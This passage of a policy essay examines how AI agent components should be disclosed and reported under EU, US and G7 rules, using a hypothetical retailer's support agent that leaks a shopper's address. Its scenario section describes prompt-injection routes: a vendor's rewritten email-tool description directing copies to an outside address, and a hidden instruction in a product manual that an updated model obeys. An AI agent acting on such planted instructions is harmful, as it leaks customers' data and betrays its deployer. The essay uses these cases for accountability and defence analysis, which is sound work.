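Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to regulators. Article 73 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a report within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Deployers must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft guidance, according to the law firm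 Taylor Wessing (2025).

The same article helps preserve evidence. A provider must notify the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, an engineer who wanted to reinstall the agent to see whether the fault returned would have to notify them first.

Sources give different start dates for these reports. The copy of Article 73 lists 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the two postponed dates. In practice, the bank's dates apply, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems haven't taken effect. The European Commission released the guidance as a draft, along with a reporting form, in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

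Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* (2025) lists early warning, accountability and public trust among the draft's aims for these reports. A confidential report after 15 days could help with accountability, but it would be a late warning for other companies using the same agent. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

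The July amendments also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some systems, including those that the developer of a general-purpose model builds on that model. The office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it, and keep relevant data and documents. An order to keep data could preserve run records that the company would otherwise delete. When the office finds that a company broke the rules, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision, so some facts may eventually reach the public.

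### American rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks.

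These laws are about catastrophes. Under SB 53, reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Developers report them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. An agent leaking an address falls far below the threshold for reporting, and neither law entitles the retailer to a list of the agent's components.

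The US government has more influence over SBOMs as a buyer. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, withdrew its earlier rules on software security. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) lets each agency decide whether its contracts should require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware.

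The earlier rules had also let agencies decide whether to request SBOMs, but they required suppliers to attest on a form that they followed secure development practices. OMB called the old processes "unproven and burdensome". "Unproven" is fair if it refers to how much time SBOMs save, but "burdensome" is more disputable. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote that SAFECode, the software-security group he leads, hadn't found the form especially burdensome. The memorandum gives no cost figures.

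In a footnote to the memorandum, OMB tells agencies that require an SBOM for a cloud platform to ask for one that covers the running environment, which would help with agents. For a hosted email server, this is much more useful than an inventory of the code the vendor released last spring. But OMB sets no deadline for answering a request.

Across all these laws, the fullest component information mostly goes to regulators, while the fastest notices contain little of it.

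| Rule | Component information | Who receives it | In time for containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notice | None required | Authority; sometimes the injured person | Perhaps, but it may not identify the faulty part |
| Cyber Resilience Act: SBOM | Top-level dependencies | Regulator on request; customers if the manufacturer agrees | Only if customers already have it |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reports | The affected product and the flaw or incident | Response teams and ENISA; affected users | Often, though users have no fixed deadline |
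| AI Act: technical documentation | Versions, structure, outside models and tools | Regulators and assessors | No |
| AI Act: supplier agreement | Whatever the companies agree | Provider of the high-risk system | Yes, if the agreement sets a deadline |
| AI Act: serious-incident report | No component list required | Regulator | Rarely |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No component list required | State government | Rarely |
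| OMB memorandum | SBOM, if the contract requires one | Federal agency | Depends on how fast the supplier answers |

### What developers publish voluntarily

For most agents, then, customers and the public depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what was disclosed about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It looked for 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents, product demos and correspondence with developers. It did not test how the agents behaved.

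They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of the gaps were in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
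| Developer refers to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Safety document about the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Cryptographic signature on the agent's web requests | 1 |

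Some of these facts would help in an incident, especially how to stop the agent and whether it keeps a record of its actions. A signature lets a website confirm that a request came from a particular company's agent, and only ChatGPT Agent provided one.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer lacks the information or withholds it from customers. The index is weighted towards large companies and describes agents as they were at the end of 2025. But the developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of them gave substantive comments. The results are good evidence that voluntary publication leaves out much of what an outsider would want to know about safety.

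### Three causes of the same leak

Staufer and colleagues also describe why responsibility for agents is hard to assign. With HubSpot's agent builder, for example, HubSpot and its business customer each control part of what the agent does, but the customer can't inspect how the underlying model works, and HubSpot can't foresee every way the customer will use the agent.

Component facts can at least show who controlled which part. For any failure, an investigator can ask who supplied the failing part, who last changed it, who configured its access, who approved it, and who should have warned others. The answers often name different companies. Here are three ways the retailer's agent could have leaked the address:

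- **Tool description.** The email vendor rewrote the description of its "send" tool, which now tells the model to copy messages to an outside address.
- **Model update.** A brand's product manual had contained a hidden instruction for a month, and the model ignored it. The provider then moved the name "clerk" to a new version, which obeyed the instruction.
- **System prompt.** A retailer's employee told the agent to send order details to any address a shopper gives. A stranger posed as the shopper.

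| Question | Tool description | Model update | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the failing part? | Email vendor | Model provider; the brand supplied the manual | Retailer |
| Who changed it? | Email vendor | Model provider | Retailer's employee |
| Who configured its access? | Retailer, which let the tool write to anyone | Retailer, which did the same and chose the alias | Retailer |
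| Who approved the change? | Nobody at the retailer | Nobody at the retailer | The employee's manager |
| Who should have warned whom? | Vendor should have warned all its customers | Provider should have announced the update | Retailer should warn other affected shoppers |
| What would show this? | Dated copies of the description | Model version on each reply; upload log | Prompt history with names and times |

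In the first case, the facts strongly suggest that the vendor is at fault. Its other customers are probably leaking data too, so the retailer should tell the vendor at once, before settling who pays. The retailer still bears some responsibility, because a limit on recipients would have stopped the copies.

The model update is much harder to judge. The leak would not have happened if the brand's manual, the provider's update or the retailer's permissions had been missing. The brand might say that a thief used its account to upload the manual, and the provider might reply that the retailer could have chosen a dated version. Whether the provider had a legal duty to announce the update depends largely on its contract, since the AI Act's supplier rules don't cover an agent like this one.

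If the system prompt caused the incident, disclosure by suppliers mainly clears them of responsibility. Their records show that the model and the email tool hadn't changed, and the retailer's prompt history shows who wrote the instruction. A retailer without that history might spend weeks blaming its suppliers.

### What the facts can't settle

Even a complete record doesn't establish negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. It can show that the retailer let its agent email anyone, but a court would still have to decide whether a careful retailer would have limited the recipients, given what it knew about hidden instructions and how much trouble the limit would have caused. Component records can help with part of that decision by showing when someone knew of a danger. If the vendor received a complaint about its tool description on Monday and told nobody until Friday, those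 dates would be important evidence.

A contract can also leave one company paying for a loss that another caused. Suppose the altered description exposes 400 shoppers and costs the retailer $80,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, which are $6,000, the retailer may recover only that much, even with perfect evidence. The limit generally can't take away the shoppers' own claims.

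The shopper has the weakest access to evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, improves that access for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers physical and psychological injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A leaked address alone wouldn't qualify, so the shopper would probably have to seek compensation under the GDPR.

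Fear of liability can make companies reluctant to report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the "mere act of notification" doesn't increase a company's liability. This protection is narrow because it doesn't stop a claimant from using the underlying facts. Broader protection might lead companies to report more frankly, but it could also leave injured people without evidence they need.

### Who should be able to see the components

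A government could require companies to disclose components to everyone, only to customers, or only to a regulator.

Public disclosure is the only option that reaches people with no contract, such as the shopper. It also lets outsiders check a company's account, as Willison did with Grok's published prompts. The usual objection is that a public inventory would help attackers find products that contain a vulnerable library. This matters less for mass attacks, since the people exploiting Log4Shell could send malicious text to every server they could find. But it is a real problem for an agent with valuable permissions, because a thief could use a public list of its tools and credentials to decide where to start. Companies also have legitimate secrets, and they may keep a document vague if they know it will be public.

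Disclosure to customers gives the facts to people who can switch off an affected system. Customers can also agree to confidentiality terms and receive details that would be dangerous to publish. But a small retailer may be unable to make a large model provider disclose anything. Suppliers complain that every customer may ask for something different. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that letting each US agency set its own terms will create uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. A standard format would reduce that burden without making the inventory public.

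A regulator can protect secrets, compel a reluctant company to disclose information, and compare many suppliers at once. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, regulators can collect SBOMs across a category of products to see how far the EU depends on particular components, which no single customer could do. But a regulator usually can't revoke the retailer's email credential during an incident, and may not have the staff to read thousands of technical files. Customers and injured people also have to trust that it is using the information well.

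The right level of disclosure depends on the fact. Customers should have the component inventory before an incident, because responders lose time if they have to request it. The deployer can keep full prompts and permission lists private and give them to a regulator during an investigation. The public should at least be able to learn which base model a product uses and when a serious fault has affected it. An injured person should be able to get the record of their own case, with other people's data removed.

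Customer-only disclosure also needs a rule for passing facts on. The retailer is the email vendor's customer, but the brands and the shopper aren't. If the vendor's contract makes everything about the server confidential, the retailer may know which change leaked the address and still be barred from telling them. The contract should let the retailer share whatever affected people need to protect themselves.

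## Choosing and testing the fields to require

Suppose the retailer is renewing its contract with its email vendor and wants to add terms about what the vendor must disclose. An obvious starting point is the list of minimum elements for AI inventories that the G7 published in May 2026. The list is broad enough to include the statistical properties of training data, but it has no element for what a credential lets an agent do.

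### The G7 list

Cybersecurity experts from the G7 countries drafted the list with the European Commission between August 2025 and February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* gives the list's publication date as 12 May. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group divides the list's 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Example for the support agent |
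|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself | Who wrote it, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Data passing between the agent and the order server |
| Models | 13 | Each model | The hosted model's name, version and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Data used during a model's life | Where the model's training text came from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that run the system | The orchestration library |
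| Security properties | 4 | Protections and known vulnerabilities | A filter for hidden instructions |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and reliability | How often the agent is offline |

The list is meant to help companies track vulnerabilities and reduce cybersecurity risks along the supply chain. It is voluntary and supplements the ordinary SBOM. ANSSI expects the list to change as AI develops.

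About a third of the elements aren't specific to AI. The ten metadata elements and seven of the model elements (name, identifier, version, producer, hash, hash algorithm and licence) match the 17 fields that CISA and its partners set out in July for ordinary SBOMs.

The list has no separate element for system prompts, permissions, credentials or run records. A company could include some of these facts under other elements, such as access rules under "security controls" and logging under "system data usage". An MCP server could go under "system components" or "infrastructure software", whose examples include tools that the AI system uses. Two companies could both follow the list and still put the same fact in different places, or leave it out, so a responder's program couldn't rely on finding it.

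The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which it acknowledged could help people assess the impact of a compromise. It decided against this because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules. That argument is reasonable for autonomy, which is hard to define, but less persuasive for credentials, because whether a credential can read a mailbox is a technical fact in any country.

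### A shorter list, or only a duty to answer

In the Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 memo on AI inventories, Allan Friedman, who led the US government's early work on SBOMs, and Nick Leiserson argue that the G7's list of elements can't set a minimum because it isn't mandatory. They also argue that the G7 drafted it without enough input from industry and researchers, and they consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. They give the number of elements as 48, though the G7's own lists add up to 50.

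Voluntary status seems the least serious of these problems, because a buyer can require the list in a contract, as with CISA's baseline. Vagueness is harder to fix. If one vendor fills in the "security controls" field with "industry-standard encryption" and another sends forty pages, the retailer can't compare them, and no program can check either answer.

Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, on top of a full SBOM. They offer the list as a starting point for discussion. They wanted fields that are useful, obtainable and possible to fill in consistently, but they acknowledge that four of the dataset fields (origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history) need more work before companies can standardise and automate them.

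Their definition of a dataset is broad enough to include documents that a system retrieves while it runs, so the retailer's document store would have an entry with a supplier and a hash or similar check. If the retailer recorded these for each file, responders could quickly identify which brand supplied the manual with the hidden instruction.

But the 21 fields don't include system prompts, permissions or approval rules. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can't fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment, and that agents and MCP make this harder. They consider the methods for managing risks that emerge during operation too immature to require of everyone. That is a good reason not to require a standard description of behaviour, but it doesn't justify leaving out permissions, which an administrator can look up in the settings of the email and order systems.

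Their alternative would require suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, but not to hand over an inventory. A customer could ask whether a new vulnerability affects a product, or whether the product contains anything from a certain company. They cite a precedent from the payment card industry, whose security standard requires companies to keep an inventory of software components but doesn't specify its format.

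This would suit the email vendor, whose hosted server may change too often for the retailer to keep a current list. The memo's sample contract language also covers more than the 21 fields, because it would require the supplier to track the tools and services in an AI system as well as its models, data and software.

The drawback is that the retailer has to wait for an answer and then trust it. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that this approach relies on suppliers' assurances about records customers can't see, and that vague requirements may not motivate suppliers to keep good records. They suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims, and outside certification could help. In an emergency, hundreds of customers may also ask the vendor the same question just when its engineers are busiest.

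A database that customers can query would avoid this delay. In an interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Friedman described OWASP's work on a standard way for programs to query a supplier's records. The retailer could then ask about one library and get an answer immediately, without receiving the whole list.

Friedman and Leiserson want both approaches. Governments would start by requiring suppliers to track their components while industry and other groups agreed on the fields for a mandatory AIBOM. Their draft law allows 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 to start changing the contract rules. The AIBOM requirement could therefore take about two years to arrive, but the duty to answer questions could begin much sooner.

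### The case for the longer list

People can't predict which facts they will need in an incident. Before the Log4j vulnerability was disclosed in December 2021, few buyers would have thought to ask about a Java logging library. Suppose someone now discovers that an attacker poisoned a public dataset three years ago. Companies that recorded the dataset's identifier could search for every model trained on it. Without that record, a company might never learn whether it had used the dataset, because the engineers who chose the data may have left and the files may no longer exist. The G7's dataset elements would be very useful in that case, even if nobody had read them before.

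One record can also serve several purposes. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests following the G7 list could help companies comply with parts of the EU AI Act. If a provider already has to document its training data for a regulator, storing the same facts in a standard format takes little extra work.

Automation could further reduce the work of disclosure. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that produces AIBOMs by extracting data from the systems that engineers use to train and run models, then using a language model to help write the document. Its developers have not yet tested it in a company's real systems. A language model can write a fluent but wrong description of a model's limitations, so someone still has to check the text.

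Software that fills in elements could save employees many hours. If a company has forty agents and an employee needs ten minutes per element, filling in all 50 elements for every agent takes 333 hours. Updating them every quarter takes 1,333 hours a year. If software can fill in 40 of the 50, the annual total falls to 267 hours.

These are good arguments for keeping a long record, but weaker ones for sending all of it to every customer, since a responder at the retailer doesn't need the average and variance of a dataset. A supplier could keep the long version for regulators and future investigations, and give customers a short version that their software can search.

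### How much of the form people fill in

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* is the largest test so far of what such records contain in practice. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used OWASP's generator to make AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and to score each AIBOM for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and none scored above 69.

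| Information | Share of AIBOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Any text in the description field | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Type of autonomy | 0% |

Even the average score of 54 overstates how informative the AIBOMs are. Every AIBOM received 20 points for basic fields, such as the name of the data format and a serial number, which a program can fill in without any information about the model. Almost all also got credit for a description, although only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

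The zeros are less reliable, because the generator may have missed information that was there. None of the AIBOMs included performance metrics, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it examined. The samples are different, but such a large gap suggests that the generator failed to copy much of what developers had written. A responder who searches the AIBOMs still wouldn't find that information.

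Some of the missing information does seem to be the developers' fault. In the AIBOM study, technical limitations appeared in 49% of the records for models that cited a paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% for models that did neither. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that only about 20% of cards covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why a model gives a certain output.

Existing tools do no better with agents. Of the tools that Wang and colleagues compared with AgentFlow, Trusera's produced the longest inventories, but they listed no agents, prompts or tools. Drako's tool listed 971 components, including 141 agents, but didn't record which agent used which tool. A responder would have learned more from a single record that the support agent uses the email server.

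Logs are another weak point. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, using criteria such as logging, log retention, and control over prompt changes. Coding agents averaged 35 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from documents averaged 21. They devised the formula themselves, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the low scores suggest that many of these agents lacked basic records.

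### How disclosure becomes paperwork

The description field in those AIBOMs shows how people can meet a requirement without disclosing anything. Free text makes this easy because a program can check that a field contains words but not that they are useful. On Open Source Security, Friedman repeated a joke that some AI inventories contain "metadata poetry". He doubted that it would be safe to use language models to interpret such text for risk analysis, since their interpretations of the same text may vary.

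A model card copied from another model's card could pass a completeness check while describing the wrong model. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) reports that most of the model cards collected from Hugging Face for the study were incomplete, and that some were barely altered copies of other cards. It attributes this to the site's lack of strict content requirements.

Accurate information is useful only if someone receives it in a form they can use. Friedman told the podcast that he knew of only one asset management tool, which companies use to track their systems, that could read SBOMs. He also recalled a government customer who wanted an inventory that went down to the load balancer, a program that spreads traffic across servers, and he wondered what the customer would do with the data. The host, Josh Bressers of Anchore, was more optimistic and said that more buyers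 were asking for SBOMs in contracts.

A disclosure can also be correct when written and wrong a month later. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes timestamps but no schedule for updates. Suppose the email vendor changes its tools at random, once every 30 days on average. The probability that a copy of the tool list is still correct after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/30), which is 97% after a day, 79% after a week and 37% after 30 days. A yearly inventory may work for a model's licence, but it would be almost useless for this tool list.

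Suppliers have little reason to be careful if they face no penalty for mistakes. Friedman and Leiserson point out that when a contract includes a bill of materials, any difference between the document and the product can count as a breach. This gives the supplier a reason to check its list. It may also encourage the supplier to write "unknown" wherever it can, so the contract should set a deadline for filling in those entries.

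### Comparing the fields

A field is worth requiring if somebody can use it to answer a question they have, and can check the answer before it goes out of date. The table applies this test to fields from the G7 list and to facts about agents that the list omits. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Field | Question it answers | Main audience | Can a computer check it? | When it goes out of date | Cost |
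|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library names and versions | Which agents contain the faulty library? | Responders | Yes, against the lock file | At the next build | Low |
| Model version with each reply | Did the model change before the leak? | Responders, regulators | Only that the provider sent one | Never, if stored with the reply | Low |
| Base model | Does a fault in another model affect this one? | Customers, public | Rarely | At the next release | Low, unless it is a trade secret |
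| Origin of training data | Could bad data explain the fault? | Developers, regulators | Rarely | At the next training run | High |
| Known limitations | Is the model suitable for this job? | Buyers | No | At the next version | Medium |
| Security controls | What protects the system? | Buyers, auditors | Some of them | When settings change | Medium |
| Hash and date of the system prompt | Did the instructions change? | Responders, regulators | Yes | At the next edit | Low |
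| Tools and their descriptions | What can the agent call, and what does the model read about it? | Responders | Yes, by querying each server | At any time | Low |
| Credentials and what they allow | What could an attacker reach? | Responders, regulators | Yes, in the systems that issued them | When an administrator changes them | Medium, and the list is sensitive |
| Approval rules | Which actions need a person? | Responders, regulators | Yes, by trying a test refund | When settings change | Low |
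| Location and lifetime of run records | Can anyone reconstruct what happened? | Everyone affected | Yes, by retrieving one | When settings change | Low to state, higher to store the records |
| Emergency contact | Who can switch it off? | Responders | No, someone has to call | When staff leave | Low |

A company can fill in some of the sensitive fields without revealing the secret itself. Dutta and Moharir warn that an inventory would fail in practice if it required complete disclosure of private prompts or credentials. A hash of the prompt is enough, and the company can describe a credential by what it allows, such as "can read the support mailbox."

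The next table scores each field for the retailer, from 0 (no help) to 3 (could change what people do or conclude). The response score covers the first day, and the accountability score covers the investigation in the months that follow. Each score is for whichever incident the field would help with most: the flaw in smallzip, the takeover of the email server, or the leaked address. These scores are also judgements, and a reader could reasonably change many of them by a point.

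| Field | On the G7 list? | Response | Accountability | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library names and versions | Yes, with the ordinary SBOM | 3 | 1 | Finds smallzip quickly |
| Model version with each reply | Version only | 2 | 3 | Shows whether an update came before the leak |
| Base model | Yes, in the model description | 1 | 2 | Matters if someone finds a fault in that model |
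| Origin of training data | Yes | 0 | 1 | The retailer can't inspect or change the data |
| Known limitations | Yes | 1 | 2 | May show that the provider had warned the retailer |
| Security controls | Yes | 1 | 1 | Too vague to act on |
| Hash and date of the system prompt | No | 2 | 3 | Clears or implicates the retailer's own staff |
| Tools and their descriptions | Partly | 3 | 3 | Reveals the vendor's rewritten "send" tool |
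| Credentials and what they allow | No | 3 | 2 | Tells responders what to revoke |
| Approval rules | No | 2 | 2 | Shows whether refunds are at risk |
| Location and lifetime of run records | No | 2 | 3 | Leads to the only record of what the agent did |
| Emergency contact | Link to a security policy file | 3 | 1 | Gets the vendor's server switched off |

Seven fields score a 3 in at least one column, and the G7 list fully covers only one of them, library names and versions. This result depends heavily on the example. The retailer rents its model, and its agent can send email and pay refunds, so the agent fields score well. A hospital that trained its own model to read X-rays would give training data a much higher score and might not have an email tool. A single list for every AI system will therefore include fields that many users don't need. A short core list for everyone, with additions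 for agents, medical devices and other uses, would be better.

In the email vendor's new contract, the retailer could ask for a searchable software inventory, dated copies of every tool description, notice before a description changes, a list of the permissions the server needs, and an emergency contact. It should also ask how long the vendor keeps its logs. The retailer controls its own prompts, credentials and approval rules, so it can record those itself.

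### Four tests of a working disclosure

The contract language from Friedman and Leiserson requires an inventory good enough for a "timely assessment" of new risks, but doesn't define "timely". The retailer could define it with practical tests, which would also show, before an emergency, whether the disclosure works.

The simplest test is a timed query, in which a manager asks without warning which agents use a certain component, in which version, and with which credentials. About half the questions should be about components the company doesn't use, because responders mostly need to rule systems out. The retailer can't easily verify a supplier's answer, so it should ask for evidence such as the lock file from the current build.

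To test what the inventory misses, an engineer can add a harmless package with an invented name to a test copy of the agent and check whether it appears in the next inventory. The engineer should host the package privately, so that a stranger can't publish malicious code under the same name and trick the agent into downloading it. Some of the planted items should be transitive dependencies, code copied by hand, new MCP tools or edited tool descriptions, since an inventory can catch one kind and miss another.

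Planting more items allows the test to establish a higher minimum recall. If an inventory has a recall of *r* and each item is an independent test, the chance of finding all *n* items is *r*^*n*. If recall were below 86%, the inventory would find 20 out of 20 items less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 95% would require finding 59 out of 59. Because omissions often come in blocks, even that result applies only to the kinds of component that the engineer planted.

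The retailer should also compare the disclosure with the running agent. A script can collect the model version from recent replies, compute the hash of the current prompt, get the list of tools from each MCP server, and read each credential's permissions from the system that issued it. Omitting a permission the agent has is a serious failure, much worse than listing one it no longer has, because responders would underestimate what an attacker could reach.

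Finally, someone should call the emergency contact on a Saturday night. The G7 element for security contacts links to the producer's security.txt file, where companies tell outsiders how to report security problems. That file might list only an email address that nobody checks until Monday. The retailer needs to reach someone who can switch off the server or revoke a credential, and it should confirm that this person has the authority to do so.

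| Test | Proposed pass mark | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timed query | Ten correct answers out of ten, within 1 hour from the retailer's staff or 4 hours from a supplier | Anchore's account of a five-minute search suggests that an hour is feasible |
| Planted component | All 20 found, including every kind planted | Dutta and Moharir's program found 33 out of 33 changes, but only in declared files |
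| Comparison with the running agent | No unlisted tools, credentials or permissions; other errors corrected within a day | Untested as a pass mark |
| Call to the contact | Within 30 minutes, reach someone who can switch off the server | Untested as a pass mark |

All four pass marks are proposals, and nobody seems to have tested whether companies that meet them handle real incidents better. If a small supplier can't answer the phone at night, the retailer could accept a slower response and give that supplier's tool fewer permissions. The retailer could repeat the tests every quarter and after any major change, and the contract could reduce the vendor's fee after two failures in a row.

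A government could test a whole list in a similar way before making it mandatory. It could run a drill that stages the same agent failure for 34 teams, giving half of them the 50 G7 elements and the other half a short list that includes tools, credentials and run records. If containment times within each group have a standard deviation of about 4 hours, 17 teams per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-hour difference between the averages. The organisers should also record which fields each team opened. They could consider dropping a field that nobody used, unless it was meant for someone outside the drill, such as an investigator or an injured customer.
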